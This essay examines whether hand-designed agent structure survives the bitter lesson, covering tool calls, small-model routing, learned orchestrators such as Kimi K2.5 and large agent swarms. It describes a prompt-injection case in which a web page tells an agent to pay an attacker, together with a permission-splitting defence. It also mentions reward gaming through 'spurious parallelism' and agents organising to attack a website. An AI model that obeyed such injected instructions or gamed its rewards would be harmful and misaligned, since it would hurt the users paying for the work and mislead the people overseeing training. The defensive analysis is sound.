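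A scaffold's rules are rarely as reliable as a law of physics. Martin's assumption that workers could write the sections of a report separately introduced a bias that a better model could not remove. Welling's argument therefore gives good reason to build in symmetries, but weaker reason to write job descriptions for agents. It also applies when an organisation has only a few dozen examples of a task and no prospect of more. Welling's example was self-driving cars. He thought computation alone would not solve most problems there, and engineers would have to supply some understanding of the physical world.

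### How a tool call works

Suppose the flood-defence report needs the yearly income from a levy of $286 on each of 48,317 households. The scaffold has already put a description of a calculator into the model's context, giving its name, what it does and what input it accepts. The model, which only produces text, writes a short request in a fixed format, naming the calculator and the expression 48317 × 286. Ordinary code outside the model recognises the request, checks that it is valid and permitted, and runs the calculator to do the multiplication. The code then adds the result, 13,818,662, to the model's context, and the model carries on writing.

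A processor can multiply two multi-digit numbers in one instruction. A network with 7 billion parameters does about 14 billion arithmetic operations to produce a single token, and it can still get a digit wrong in the middle of an answer it works out without a tool. Longer reasoning makes mistakes less likely but uses more tokens. It makes little sense to use a larger network just to multiply numbers.

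Databases have a similar advantage for facts, because someone can correct a record without retraining anything, and the system can report where a figure came from. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) cites RETRO, a DeepMind model with 7.5 billion parameters and a large external text database, which performed comparably to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at predicting text. A proof checker offers a different advantage, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

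A person or a model still has to choose among these tools, enter the right input and interpret the result. If the model enters last year's number of households, a calculator will give an exact answer for the wrong year. A proof checker can confirm a theorem that isn't quite the one the user wanted.

### Specialised parts or a general skill

Tools can be read as specialised modules whose success counts against the bitter lesson. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator. He expects the objection that calculators aren't AI, and replies that it holds only by definition, because it limits "AI" to whatever people have failed to solve by writing explicit rules. On this reading, a capable agent is a hybrid, and some of its best parts are designed entirely by people.

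On the other reading, using tools is a general skill that a model learns and applies across jobs. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, is an early example. Its developers let it insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained it on them. This taught it when to call tools that people had written, such as a calculator. According to Belcak and colleagues, it outperformed the much larger GPT-3 by using tools.

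Developers now train models directly to use tools. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1 for agentic tasks and that the model led two tool-use leaderboards but only tied with two others on a broader index of ability.

The two readings mostly concern different decisions. A model does not need to learn multiplication from data, because the calculator's rules are already exactly right. In the earlier formula, its bias is zero. But when to multiply, and which numbers, depends on the report, and hand-written rules for those choices are likely to become a burden. The bitter lesson is therefore a much stronger argument against those rules than against the calculator.

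The usefulness of tools therefore refutes the idea that one network should do every computation itself, which few people defend. It does not settle whether people must design the specialised parts. The browser agent that lacked an upload function wrote one, so a general model produced a narrow, conventional piece of software. If models write most such tools, systems could become more modular even as people design less of them.

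### Small models for narrow jobs

Engineers have a financial reason to use specialised models even where a large general one would do the work well. In a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are good enough for most of what agents do, easier to adapt and necessarily cheaper. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

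They observe that an agent often uses only a small part of a large model's ability. The flood-defence searcher, for instance, might call a model thousands of times to extract a city, a year and an amount from a document. The output must always have the same format because other code reads it, and a large model's other abilities don't help with that. A small model trained on that one format may make fewer formatting mistakes.

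Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and arithmetic than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model, or training it further on examples of the job, takes a few hours on graphics processors. They also report that the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, leading general models in 2024, at tool calling.

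"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also describes how a company could switch from a large model to smaller ones. The company starts by recording every call to the large model and every reply, then removes private information and groups similar calls. With 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it can use the large model's replies to fine-tune a small, cheaper model for each common group of calls, and send those calls to the new model. It repeats the process as the work changes.

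They propose that a system use small models by default and call a large one when a task needs broader reasoning or open conversation. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends the same arrangement, reserving large models for cases such as safety-critical judgement or combining many long documents.

Here is an invented example of the saving. A small model costs $0.02 per task and settles 70% of tasks. The other 30% go on to a large model that costs $1.00. Every task pays for the first attempt, so the average cost is

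0.02 + 0.30 × 1.00 = $0.32

Sending everything to the large model would cost $1.00, so routing saves about two-thirds. More generally, if the small model costs *c*, the large one costs *L* and the small one resolves a share *p* of requests, the average cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Routing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*L*, which is only 2% in this example.

That calculation holds only if the system can recognise the 30%. If 5 of every 100 tasks come back from the small model with an unnoticed error that costs $20 to fix, and the large model would have got them right, the errors add $1.00 to the average cost per task and bring the cheap system's total to $1.32. Routing works best where checking is easy, for example when code can test whether an extracted amount appears in the document. If building and maintaining the specialist costs $50,000, a company also needs about 74,000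 tasks to earn that back at a saving of $0.68 each.

Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. They argue that fine-tuning and extra test-time compute can make up the difference on a narrow job, and that agent systems break complex problems into simple parts before the small model sees them. A weakness of the second argument is that a person usually writes the procedure for breaking up the problem, and this is the part of a scaffold that a stronger model is least likely to need. If one agent plans, searches and writes in a continuous loop, there may be far fewer identical, simple calls to hand over to a small model.

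The paper is more cautious about economies of scale in hosting. A provider with one popular model can keep its machines busy all day, while a company with a dozen specialists may leave most of its machines idle and also needs staff to run them. The paper accepts this as a valid argument and says "the jury is still out".

### When the general model is also cheap

The objection about hosting looks stronger since Meta released Muse Ember, a small general model, in November 2026. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents it as suited to the work that agents repeat all day, such as tool calls, routing, extraction and coding subtasks. These are largely the jobs for which Belcak and colleagues recommended small specialists.

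Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember costs an average of $0.14 per task on the Intelligence Index, the testing company's set of agentic, coding, reasoning and knowledge tests. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general model from Anthropic, also scores 36 but costs $0.41. Muse Wonder, Meta's largest general model in the comparison, scores 44 and costs $6.95, roughly fifty times as much as Muse Ember for eight more points. Muse Ember takes an average of 4.2 minutes per task and Muse Wonder takes 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a comparison of Meta's models.

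If a general model costing $0.14 replaces the $0.02 specialist in the invented example, settles a share *q* of tasks and passes the rest to the $1.00 model, the average cost is 0.14 + (1 − *q*). This is less than $0.32 when *q* is above 82%. A general model that costs seven times as much as the specialist can therefore reduce the average cost if the share of tasks it settles is more than 12 percentage points higher, and the company has no model to train or maintain. For a job as simple as pulling dates out of invoices, a specialist that already settles nearly everything would keep its advantage.

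Routing may also remain useful even if every model is general. If Muse Ember could complete 70% of a workload like the index's tasks and Muse Wonder handled the rest, the average cost would be 0.14 + 0.30 × 6.95, or about $2.23 per task, against $6.95 for using Muse Wonder throughout. The saving comes from matching the size of the model to the difficulty of the task, which supports using several models but is little evidence for specialising them. Meta quotes the founder of the coding-agent company Cline describing teams that cut costs this way by running Muse Ember as a subagent.

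Hosting by a large provider seems to matter a good deal. Meta also offers Muse Glimmer, a general model with 30 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Artificial Analysis gives it a score of 6 on the current index and lists its price as $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 and $0.50 for Muse Ember. In this case, the model that a company could run itself is weaker than Muse Ember and costs more when bought from a provider.

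The index ranks general models, so it does not show that Muse Ember beats a good specialist at the specialist's own job. Muse Ember also did poorly on a test of factual knowledge, answering 21.1% of questions correctly against 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. Artificial Analysis counts declining to answer partly in the model's favour, since it rarely makes things up. A database could supply many of the missing facts, so cheap general models may increase the use of tools even as they reduce the need for specialist models.

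Prices like these also complicate Brooks's complaint about cost. In 2019 he warned that only very large companies could afford to train many of the leading networks, and he urged people to count the total cost of a solution, including human design work and energy. But a small firm can now use a network that a large company trained for a few cents per task. The fair comparison is between that price and the full cost of a specialised system, including the engineers who maintain it.

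### Reasons that do not depend on ability

Some of the arguments for dividing an AI system into parts have little to do with whether a single model could do all the work. Companies separate duties between employees for similar reasons. An accountant may be able to approve her own expenses, but her employer still asks someone else to do it.

Permissions are the clearest case for separate modules. Suppose an agent reads web pages about flood insurance and can also pay data providers. A malicious page could include an instruction to send money to the attacker. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from the text they are given to read, and ICLR Blogposts lists this among the faults that developers do not know how to fix. A safer system uses one agent to read web pages and another to make payments, with neither able to do the other's job. The reading agent can send the paying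 agent only one choice from a list of four approved providers.

The information argument against handovers now works in the designer's favour. Let *A* be the attacker's instruction and *M* the message between the agents. Because *M* can take only four values,

*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ log₂ 4 = 2 bits

The attacker might still get the system to choose the wrong provider, but cannot send it a new account number. If the reader could send a paragraph of free text, most of the protection would disappear, because the paragraph could repeat the malicious instruction. A more capable model may resist more of these attacks, but the restriction works even when the model fails to resist.

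Separate parts are also easier to test. Suppose a searcher finds the right source 95% of the time and a writer uses it correctly 90% of the time, so about 86% of answers are right. After an update, only 76% are right. A test of the whole system reveals the drop, and a separate test on fixed sources shows that the writer's accuracy has fallen to 80%. Engineers can read a single agent's record of its work, but the agent has no fixed boundary where they can feed in the same sources and compare results. Separate tests can give false confidence, though. Cognition's two subagents could each have passed a test of their own part and still produced pieces that did not fit together.

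An audit requires a record of what the system did, with what data and on whose authority. Tool calls provide this record because ordinary code handles each request and can store it before carrying it out. Belcak and colleagues recommend encrypting the logs and limiting who can read them, since they may contain private data. A single agent produces the same records if it has to act through tools, so audit is a better argument for controlled tools than for a team of agents.

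Independent checking requires a second component, and its independence matters more than its assigned role. If a writer makes an error in 10% of reports and a reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 2% of reports go out wrong. If both are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the reviewer might miss 80%, and then 8% go out wrong. Giving the reviewer a fresh context can remove some shared mistakes, as Cognition found with its code reviewer, but not those that come from training. A proof checker, software tests or a model from another developer is more likely to catch those.

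How much of a team's structure these reasons protect is debatable. *Ingest*, a commentary on an essay about the future of agent teams, objects to the essay's forecast that stronger models will dissolve most of today's fixed roles. Earlier pipelines disappeared because they made up for weaknesses that models no longer had, but some roles may serve other purposes. The accountant's approver is one such role, but the planner, searcher and writer mostly are not, because nobody needs to prevent a planner from writing. An engineer who wants lasting structure would do better to divide the system by permissions, private data and checks than by stages of the work.

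Privacy rules may also force developers to split a system in ways that don't improve its performance. Suppose two hospitals want to compare recovery times, but neither may send its patient records outside. Each can run a model on its own machines and share only approved totals. A single agent that read both sets of records might find more, but the hospitals cannot lawfully build it. Where an outside provider is allowed, privacy still affects the price. Tunguz (2026), in *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, reports that Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens for Muse Spark 1.3 when a customer keeps its data private, and $0.10 when Meta may train on it. Many companies cannot accept the discount because, as Tunguz notes, enterprise contracts and compliance rules forbid providers to train on customer data. Both hospitals could use a general model with downloadable weights, such as Muse Glimmer,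 instead of a specialist medical model, if it could read the records well enough.

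## The case for many agents that learn to organise themselves

A company that needs many agents could train a model to organise them instead of defining their roles by hand. The model would learn when to create other agents, what to ask of them and how to combine their answers. People who favour this approach agree that hand-designed organisation will not last, but they expect large numbers of agents to remain in use.

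Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain made this case for Epoch AI in August 2025. They compared fixed agent roles to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to GPT-4 prompts until developers trained models that did not need it. Ho and Denain expected models to learn coordination through training too, including how many subagents to start, how to divide the task and what to do when two subagents interfere with each other. They think this is part of what Noam Brown means when he says he wants to apply the bitter lesson to multi-agent research.

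### Why anyone would want many agents

On a hard problem, nobody can say in advance which steps will work, so several instances trying different strategies have a better chance than one. Ho and Denain concede that much of the improvement comes simply from using more tokens, but they argue that a single agent could not use that many well, because models still handle very long contexts badly. On the coding benchmark LoCoDiff, for example, models make more mistakes when the context is long and full of similar code.

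Parallel work also saves time, and Ho and Denain point out that AI developers value this for their own research. A developer who has to wait several days to see how a new reward affects a model can't try many rewards.

Their remaining reason is memory. While a model writes, the computer stores intermediate results for every token in the context, in what engineers call the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them. Suppose a job has five independent subtasks of 20,000 tokens each. If one agent does them in order, the cache grows to 100,000 tokens because it keeps everything from the earlier subtasks. Five agents working at once also fill 100,000 tokens, but only for a fifth of the time. A single agent that cleared its context after each subtask would save just as much, since its cache would never exceed 20,000 tokens. The memory advantage therefore comes from short contexts, and parallel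 work is only one way to get them.

Ho and Denain accept that customers will often prefer a cheaper, slightly worse answer, and that large gains are limited to tasks whose parts need little shared context. They believe most economically valuable work consists of such tasks, but call the actual proportion an open question.

### Anthropic's research system

Proponents' main example is Claude Research, which Anthropic described in June 2025. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context window, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context, because anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. The programmer Simon Willison had doubted that running several prompts was worth the trouble when one good prompt usually works. Anthropic's account convinced him, and his commentary, *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025),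 quotes it at length.

In Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, which would raise a score of 40 to about 76. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

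The team also used far more computation. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. According to ZenML, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's evaluation. Much of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens.

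Anthropic's engineers designed much of how the agents were organised themselves. Agents in early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. The engineers corrected this mainly by rewriting prompts. They specified one subagent for searching and another for citations, and told the lead agent to start by running several subagents at once, typically three.

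A fixed number suits some questions better than others. Suppose one agent would need *w* minutes to do all the reading for a job. The orchestrator needs *s* minutes for planning and writing, plus *c* minutes to brief each subagent and read its findings. With *n* subagents the job takes

*T*(*n*) = *s* + *w* / *n* + *cn*

minutes, which is shortest when *n* is the square root of *w* / *c*. Let *s* be 10 and *c* be 1.5. A question with 6 minutes of reading goes fastest with two subagents, which take 16 minutes. Three take 16.5, so a rule of three does almost no harm, whereas fifty would take 85. But for a question with 600 minutes of reading, three subagents take about 215 minutes and twenty take 70.

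The engineer writing the prompt doesn't know *w*, but an agent that has started on the question can estimate it. Ho and Denain argue that whoever has the relevant information about the task should make such choices.

### How to train an orchestrator

Ho and Denain thought that announcements of models trained to coordinate might come within a year or two. About five months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a model that had learned to create and direct a team of subagents, which Moonshot calls an agent swarm. Moonshot disclosed that it trained the orchestrator, which directs the subagents, by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found no other industrial system in its collection whose developers had explicitly disclosed this.

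Moonshot starts training with a model that can already use tools and gives it two more actions, one for creating a subagent and one for giving that subagent a task. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct swarms, lists what an orchestrator may specify for each new subagent: its role, the model that will run it, the tools it may use and the text in its context. The orchestrator fills in these details much as it would fill in a search query.

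The orchestrator then attempts many jobs. Moonshot wrote training prompts that require wide searches, several separate lines of reasoning, long documents or bulk downloads. None of the prompts includes an instruction to use subagents, but an agent working alone would struggle to finish the jobs within the step limit. Suppose one job is the flood-defence report on 12 cities. In some attempts the orchestrator does all the research itself, and in others it creates subagents. Each attempt receives a reward.

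The reward has three parts:

reward = *λ*₁*P* + *λ*₂*F* + *Q*

*Q* measures the quality of the final result. *P* rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and *F* rewards it when they finish their subtasks. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on *Q*.

A made-up example shows why Moonshot added *P* and *F*. Early in training, an agent working alone gets an average *Q* of 0.5, while an inexperienced orchestrator with a clumsy team gets 0.4. If only *Q* counted, training would steer the orchestrator away from teams before it had learned to use them, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. If both weights are 0.2 and any attempt with many subagents gets a *P* of 1, the team scores 0.6 and the lone agent still scores 0.5, so the orchestrator keeps practising with teams.

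But it could also create ten subagents, ignore them, do the work alone and score 0.7. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. With *F* included, a team that finishes 80% of its subtasks gets another 0.16 and reaches 0.76, while an agent that ignores its subagents stays at 0.7. If practice later raises the team's *Q* to 0.7, the team still beats the lone agent's 0.5 once the bonuses are removed.

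Moonshot handles delay through a budget, which it counts in critical steps. It divides an attempt into stages and counts only the slowest subagent in each:

critical steps = sum over stages *t* of (*m*ₜ + max over *i* of *s*ₜᵢ)

Here *m*ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, usually one, and *s*ₜᵢ is the number that subagent *i* takes. If each of the 12 cities needs ten steps, a single agent uses 120. An orchestrator that creates 12 subagents, one per city, uses 11 for that stage. If it gives six cities to one subagent and one city each to six others, it uses 61. The budget therefore favours dividing the work evenly, but it does not discourage waste, because 24 subagents that duplicate one another's searches would also count as 11 steps.

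### Who gets the blame

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of tracing a bad result to the agent that caused it. Suppose a question needs correct facts from four subagents, each of which is right 90% of the time. All four are right in about 66% of attempts, so even a perfect division of the work fails about a third of the time. In most of those failures only one subagent made a mistake, so training that adjusted all four based on the shared result would usually punish three that had done their job.

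Moonshot avoids this by freezing the subagents. They run on earlier, fixed versions of the model, and training treats their output as something the orchestrator observes, like a web page. Their error rate on a given kind of subtask then stays constant, so over enough attempts the better ways of dividing the work get higher average rewards. To save computation, Moonshot starts with small subagents and moves to larger ones later.

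The drawback is that only the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 learns to coordinate. Its subagents are frozen, so they don't get better at noticing ambiguous instructions or at telling the orchestrator when they find something that belongs to another part of the job. Walden Yan of Cognition thought these were the skills that agents most lacked.

### What the swarm gained

Moonshot tested the swarm against a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp requires agents to locate facts that are hard to find on the web, WideSearch requires them to gather large collections of facts, and the third is Moonshot's own. On BrowseComp, Moonshot also tested a single agent that used discard-all, which throws away the accumulated history when the context overflows.

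| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with discard-all | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Moonshot emphasises the gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but clearing the context accounts for 14.3 of those points without any subagents, and the swarm adds only 3.5. On WideSearch, according to Kimi's announcement, the single agent ran without context clearing, and Moonshot counted any task that overflowed its context as a failure. Moonshot also designed the tasks in its own benchmark to reward parallel work. I expect a single agent tested more fairly to close part of both gaps.

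The savings in time are more convincing. The swarm needed at most a third of the single agent's time to reach the same score on WideSearch, and sometimes less than a quarter. As Moonshot raised the target score from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, while the swarm's stayed comparatively low. This is the expected benefit of parallel work, since a higher target requires more searches and most of them are independent.

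Moonshot advertises the swarm as having no predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows. The swarm still has specialised roles, but a trained model creates them. In the announcement, an orchestrator creates an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker. People still decided that there would be one orchestrator, that subagents would report only to it, and that on BrowseComp it could take at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. They also chose the rewards and wrote training tasks that favour parallel work. This is the same shift Brooks described, with human design moving from the finished system into the training, but it is worthwhile if one trained orchestrator can organise thousands of different jobs.

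### Orchestrators after Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, compared with 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. The survey of reinforcement learning for agent teams treats these numbers as evidence of what the product can do, not as a training result that others could reproduce. It also notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run agents in parallel, but finds no public objective for training them as a team.

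*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, scored 91.2% on BrowseComp. That is 12.8 points above K2.5's swarm, which was only 3.5 points above a single agent with discard-all. On this benchmark, moving to a better model has raised the score more than organising agents into a swarm did.

Researchers have meanwhile worked on the problems that Moonshot's method leaves open. *Kimi K2.5* does not penalise total work, so an orchestrator can waste tokens. The reward in *E³-Orch* (2026) covers the resources used in execution, the quality of the result and whether the plan is complete enough to carry out. *E³-Orch* also uses branching to help identify which decisions improved the result. For example, when the orchestrator has to divide the flood-defence report either by city or by type of levy, training runs both options from the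 same starting point. If dividing by city scores 0.8 and dividing by levy scores 0.6, the difference is much better evidence about that decision than two unrelated attempts would give, though it requires extra runs. The subagents stay frozen here too.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes how a single final result combines the effects of even the orchestrator's own decisions, such as how to split the task, how the parts should work together and which worker should do each part. Its system, DEORCH, plans in two stages so that splitting the task and arranging the collaboration receive separate learning signals. LEMON, an earlier system, changes one field of the plan at a time and measures the effect. For instance, changing only the worker for the third subtask shows what that assignment contributed.

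A subagent with bad instructions may also carry on until it runs out of steps. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can pause and return control when it needs a change, and the orchestrator then adjusts the subagent's setup or delegates something else. This is closer to the conversation between colleagues that Yan wanted. A learned organisation may still not beat a single agent with the same computation, and some automatically designed teams have failed to.

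### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger group of agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach unbounded speeds within a finite time. The agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

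According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), on 1 September the company set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several easier ones, using an unreleased model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two are to prove that flows stay smooth, and two are to prove that they can break down. OpenAI suggested the smoothness versions and the breakdown versions to separate groups. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler result,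 and switched them to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

They also encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

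OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes work. If 10,000 agents did all of it, each wrote an average of about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, which is roughly three an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents wrote most of that text for their own use.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million.

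The project had little formal organisation for its size. Nobody gave the agents job titles or told them which lemma to prove. But OpenAI's staff made the decisions a research director would make, choosing which problems to attempt, which groups would look for a breakdown, when to move resources and when to share ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous and as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions seem right.

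### What 10,000 agents leave open

The proof shows that a large, loosely organised group of agents can solve an extremely hard problem. We can't tell whether the group was better than a single agent, because OpenAI reported no single-agent run that used the same amount of compute. Such a run would hardly be possible, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 hours, or about a century for one agent writing at the same speed. For the Euler problem, which took nearly 100 agents 50 hours, one agent would need about seven months.

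A more practical comparison would use the same 10,000 agents with their messages switched off. Suppose an agent working alone has a probability *p* of finding a proof. The probability that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds one is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

With *p* at 1 in 5,000, this is about 86%. Lean can distinguish a correct proof from the failures, so many agents that never communicated could in principle have succeeded too. OpenAI's account makes that less plausible, since the winning group built on ideas from others, but only a run without messages would measure how much the sharing helped. The model also changed partway through, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of the organisation from the effect of a more capable model.

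The most famous AI proof of November 2026 doesn't settle the question either. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He worked with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026). The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Even at five tokens a line, it would fill a million-token context window 87 times, so Claude must have worked on it in many pieces. But neither the proof's length nor the fact that one mathematician worked with Claude shows whether thousands of agents wrote those pieces at once or a few wrote them in turn. Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing power he used, according to *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann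 hypothesis...* (Grey Enlightenment, 2026).

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By September the two had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex extensively. Two experts who directed AI closely for many months and 10,000 agents that worked for four days with light direction both produced solutions to the same problem.

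### Mollick changes his mind

The Navier–Stokes run persuaded Ethan Mollick that he had been wrong about managing agents. In 2025 he had used the bitter lesson to predict that ChatGPT agent would improve faster than the hand-built Manus, but he did not expect the lesson to apply to his own subject. He thought people would have to organise agents much as they build a company, and that working out how would take time. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published on 1 October, Mollick (2026) calls OpenAI's coordination structure "remarkably thin" and asks how a human manager could ever have decided which of 2.7 million messages mattered. He concludes that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

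In a small example of his own, Mollick asked Codex, in a mode that allows it to delegate, to brainstorm and evaluate ideas for a post, and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers), it started thirteen. Later in October he used a version of Claude in which a single orchestrator creates other agents as needed. Given a couple of sentences of guidance, it did the research and graphics for *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) and caught an arithmetic mistake he had made.

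These examples show that Mollick now has to do very little organising. They are weaker evidence that the agents organise themselves well, because he doesn't compare the post ideas from one, three and thirteen agents. The larger team also followed roles that he had suggested. Suggesting roles in a few sentences is much less work than writing hundreds of lines of instructions, but the roles still come from somebody's idea of how to plan a post. Mollick also mentions an incident in which agents organised themselves to attack a website.

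### Is a swarm just one model?

Someone who favours the single model can reply that 10,000 copies of one model are still one general model run many times at once, so the success of swarms supports the single model rather than teams. *The Illusion of the Swarm*, by lambpetros, makes the related argument that many teams built from one model are a temporary way round limits on routing, state and coordination, and that engineers should fold the agents back into one as those limits ease.

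The reply seems correct for copies that never communicate. Running them is a form of repeated sampling, like self-consistency, and calling them a team adds nothing. The reply is less convincing once the copies exchange messages. Two copies that have read different documents have different information, so the result depends on what they tell each other. If one copy finds that a promising lemma is false and doesn't report it, a thousand others may waste a day on it, however capable the model is. Even when all the copies have identical weights, somebody or something has to decide which of them to tell about the lemma.

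Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* similarly argues that even generally intelligent agents face limits when working alone, and that groups can accomplish far more, as human societies do. The comparison with people is imperfect because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots that colleagues with different training would not. Telling one copy to act as a physicist and another as a fact checker changes what each looks for but gives neither new knowledge.

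The objection does succeed against the claim that swarms prove AI needs specialised models. K2.5's subagents run on earlier versions of K2.5, and every agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes groups used the same general model. Their specialisation consisted of instructions, documents and what they had found so far, all of which disappeared when the job ended.

It is harder to say how long separate agents will remain necessary. Ho and Denain limited their forecast to the following one or two years, and they could not rule out future models handling parallel work internally. If a single model could follow hundreds of lines of thought at once and pass results between them, it would have no clear number of agents.

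## Sutton's own view: language models are not yet the general method

Sutton expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models, much as AlphaGo Zero overtook a program that had started from human games. He doesn't think a language model is the kind of general method he had in mind, although people who expect a single model to win and people who expect swarms mostly assume it is.

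In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton called it an interesting question whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they improve with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet". If learners that gather their own data supersede language models, he said, that will be another instance of the lesson.

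Language models therefore fit half of his 2019 description. They learn, but from text that records people's conclusions, and adding processors does not produce more human-written text.

### The supply of human text

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Epoch AI projects that developers will exhaust the stock of public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032 (cited in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...*).

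Many developers have turned to synthetic data, such as text that one model writes for another to learn from. Sutton criticised this in August 2026 on the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said that nobody can have synthetic data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world captures only a microscopic part of it. Somebody also has to decide what data to generate, so the approach still depends on human judgement.

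Findings on synthetic data are more mixed. As The Next Web recounts, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when developers add synthetic text to the human text. Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where code can check an answer whether a person or a model wrote it.

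In slides for ICLR Blogposts, the linguist Anna Rogers agrees that a model cannot make up the facts it needs. But she concludes that language systems will always depend on people, because human knowledge is a large part of what they model. In her view, Sutton's comparison with games, where information is freely available, doesn't apply to language.

Silver and Sutton also think imitation limits how good a model can become. They imagine that an agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the answers of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by running experiments, and an agent that only learns to satisfy the experts of its day has no way to make that kind of advance.

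### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton call the next stage of AI the era of experience. An agent would have one stream of actions and observations lasting months or years, instead of short conversations from which it retains little. It would act through software, instruments and robots as well as text. It might also find ways of reasoning that work better than human language.

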